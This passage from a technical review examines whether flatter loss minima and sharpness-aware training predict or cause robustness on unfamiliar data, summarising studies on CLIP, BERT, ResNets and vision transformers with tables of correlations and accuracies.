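| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, augmentation | The same three sets | Negative |
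| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | HANS, a set of misleading sentence pairs | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets and 200 transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | Corrupted images | No clear trend |

A negative relation means that flatter models made more mistakes. With the confidence correction, sharpness separated vision transformers trained with dropout and similar methods from those trained without them, but the two groups did not show a corresponding difference in error. Without the correction, the flattest vision transformers tended to have the highest error on both ordinary and unfamiliar images.

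The flatter CLIP models probably did worse because they were fine-tuned at higher learning rates, not because they were flat. Higher rates led to flatter models but also changed the features that CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that those original features work better on sketches and renditions.

The CLIP comparison is partly a study of forgetting, because CLIP could already recognize many sketches before fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned version that fails on them may have lost that ability. The comparison measures the sharpness of the ImageNet loss after fine-tuning, whereas the argument about forgetting concerns the sharpness of the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that models pretrained with SAM forget less.

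The BERT models give a cleaner test because they all started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same sentence pairs with the same settings. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but on one part of HANS their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. If flatness protected against unfamiliar data, the effect should have been easy to detect across such a wide range. But the correlation between sharpness and error was only 0.04, which means that the sharper model had the higher error in about 52% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance.

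Large models often stop training before reaching a minimum, so their worst-case sharpness may reflect the gradient more than the curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues addressed this on CIFAR-10 by keeping only networks with at most 1% training error. They also tried 12 definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of augmentation, sharper networks had higher error on ordinary test images. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with the confidence correction and −0.36 without it. Among the transformers, it was as low as −0.68 without the correction. The trend was even less clear on corrupted images.

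These are correlations, and a different measure of sharpness might predict generalization better. But Andriushchenko and colleagues searched thoroughly for a relation in settings where one should appear. They seem right to conclude that "flatter minima generalize better" is not a safe generalization, and the evidence against it is at least as strong for unfamiliar data as for ordinary test data.

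### When the flattest solution is the wrong one

Even a perfect measure of sharpness would not settle the matter, because the flattest way to fit the training data can be wrong for new data. The diagonal network from the study of feature drift shows how. It has two input coordinates, and its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Suppose it has one training example, the input (1, 2) with the target 2. Two of the many ways to fit it are:

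- Set u₁ = v₁ = √2 and the other weights to zero, so that the output is 2x₁. The trace of the Hessian is 4.
- Set u₂ = v₂ = 1 and the other weights to zero, so that the output is x₂. The trace is 8.

The first solution is the flattest by this measure, and it is correct if the true rule is 2x₁. But if the true rule is x₂, the flattest solution gives 2 for the new input (1, 0), where the answer should be 0, while the sharper solution is correct everywhere. The two coordinates always appeared together in training, so both rules fit the data. On new data that separates the coordinates, the network that learned the wrong rule will make errors, but curvature can't be used to predict which network that is.

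*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen et al., 2023) identifies three cases in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably leads to good generalization. In the second, some of the flattest solutions fail on new examples, and training for flatness fails too. In the third, some of the flattest solutions fail, but training for flatness still finds one that works, so something other than flatness must be guiding the training. These results concern new examples from the same source as the training data. Since flatness doesn't guarantee good generalization even there, it can't be relied on as a guarantee when the source changes as well.

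SAM may therefore help with unfamiliar data for reasons other than flatness. One possible reason is that it helps networks learn features they would otherwise neglect, an effect Springer and colleagues found in image networks. A network that has learned to recognize both the bird and its background can still use the bird when the background changes.

### Sharper networks that cope better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, examined how common training methods affect both sharpness and robustness. They trained image networks with weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops), SAM, and combinations of these. For each of ten random seeds, every version started from the same weights and received the data in the same order, so the differences between them come from the training method.

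They tested each trained network on images with added noise, compression, altered contrast and other corruptions. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For example, if a network is 90% confident about a group of images but gets 70% of them right, the gap is 0.2.

These results are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness is the κ of Petzka and colleagues, which is higher for sharper networks. The drop is the difference between the two accuracies.

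| Training | Relative flatness | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Drop | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35 | 72.0% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 0.186 |
| Weight decay | 60 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 13.5 | 0.174 |
| SAM | 75 | 79.4% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 0.108 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 89 | 80.2% | 67.1% | 13.1 | 0.096 |
| Augmentation | 2,903 | 88.6% | 68.8% | 19.8 | 0.077 |
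| Augmentation and SAM | 4,971 | 90.8% | 71.4% | 19.4 | 0.014 |

The network trained in the ordinary way was the flattest, but it performed worst on corrupted images and was the worst calibrated. The sharpest network did best on both. The ordinary network was also the flattest by two other measures of sharpness. Even SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima, produced sharper networks than ordinary training.

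However, most of the gain on corrupted images comes from being better at recognizing images in general. The ordinary network lost 13.4 points of accuracy to corruption. The best network, which was sharper, lost 19.4 but was still more accurate on corrupted images. The SAM network lost about as much as the ordinary one. Whether the sharper networks count as more robust depends on whether robustness is measured by accuracy on corrupted images or by the drop from clean ones.

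TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, provides a better example of a sharper network that loses less accuracy on corrupted images. Augmentation hardly changed accuracy on clean images (50.3% without it and 50.8% with it) but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 28.3% to 34.5%, so the gap between the two shrank from about 22 points to 16. The augmented network was also far sharper, with a Fisher–Rao norm (a measure that does not depend on the scale of each layer) of 25.9 instead of 0.5. On the same data, SAM alone made the network slightly flatter by this measure and did not significantly change accuracy on corrupted images.

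#### Why regularized networks can be sharper

Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained small networks to separate points on two circles, one inside the other, and then moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but their minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. A network at a sharp minimum therefore hasn't necessarily memorized its training data.

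In that experiment, however, sharpness does accompany lower tolerance to changes in the input. When the inner circle's radius is nine-tenths of the outer circle's, a point needs to move only a twentieth of the outer radius to reach the halfway line between them. This narrow gap comes from the data, so no network that classifies both circles correctly can avoid it.

Confidence may explain more of the difference between the image networks. The ordinary network got essentially all its training images right, while the one trained with augmentation and SAM got about 98%. All three measures of sharpness shrink towards zero as a network becomes nearly certain of its training images. The ordinary network may therefore look flat because it is extremely confident, and its poor calibration suggests it was overconfident on new images. The same effect made Walter and colleagues' scaled classifiers flatter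 without making them any better. Applying a confidence correction to the matched networks would show how much of the difference in sharpness remains.

Accuracy on unfamiliar data does not consistently rise or fall with sharpness. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the radius of SAM's uphill step on CIFAR-10 and got the best accuracy on corrupted images, 68.5%, with a radius of 0.25. Doubling that radius made the network sharper still by the Fisher–Rao norm, but accuracy on corrupted images fell to 52.8%, below that of ordinary training. The smallest radius, 0.0025, made the network flatter than ordinary training did and slightly more accurate on corrupted images, at 60.1%.

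They also compared plots of the loss surface along two directions. Researchers often use such plots as evidence that a method finds flat minima, as in the work on SWAD. The plots often showed a broader basin for the regularized networks, even when the numerical measures showed greater sharpness. A network with millions of weights has far too many directions for a plot of two to establish whether a minimum is flat.

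Because the seeds were matched, this is good evidence that a training method can raise both sharpness and accuracy on corrupted images. This doesn't show that sharpness caused the improvement, and Mason-Williams and colleagues say the causal relation is unresolved. They also leave other optimizers, including Adam and AdamW, to future work, and they haven't yet defined complexity precisely.

### Whether flatness predicts or causes robustness

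Flatness doesn't reliably predict robustness to new inputs. It worked to some extent within narrow groups of models, such as the small networks that Zou and colleagues tested on rotated digits. Across larger groups, even the direction of the relation changed. This limits its use, because a predictor should work even when nobody knows which group a model belongs to.

There is also little reason to think that flatness causes robustness. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling a network's units can change its sharpness enormously without changing its output for any input. Scaling up a classifier's last layer makes the classifier flatter without changing any of its decisions. Both kinds of rescaling change flatness and almost nothing else, and accuracy on unfamiliar data stays the same. Training methods such as SAM and weight averaging can raise that accuracy, but they also change the function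 the network computes, which could account for the whole improvement.

Flatness and robustness sometimes go together, most plausibly because the same training choice affects both. For example, a high learning rate can make a network flatter and more robust when it trains from scratch, but can damage a pretrained model's good features during fine-tuning.

Flatness is most likely to matter when a shift in the data has the same effect as a single small change to the weights, as when every image is dimmed slightly. Even then, measuring the loss on the dimmed images gives the same result as measuring it along that weight change, and is much easier.
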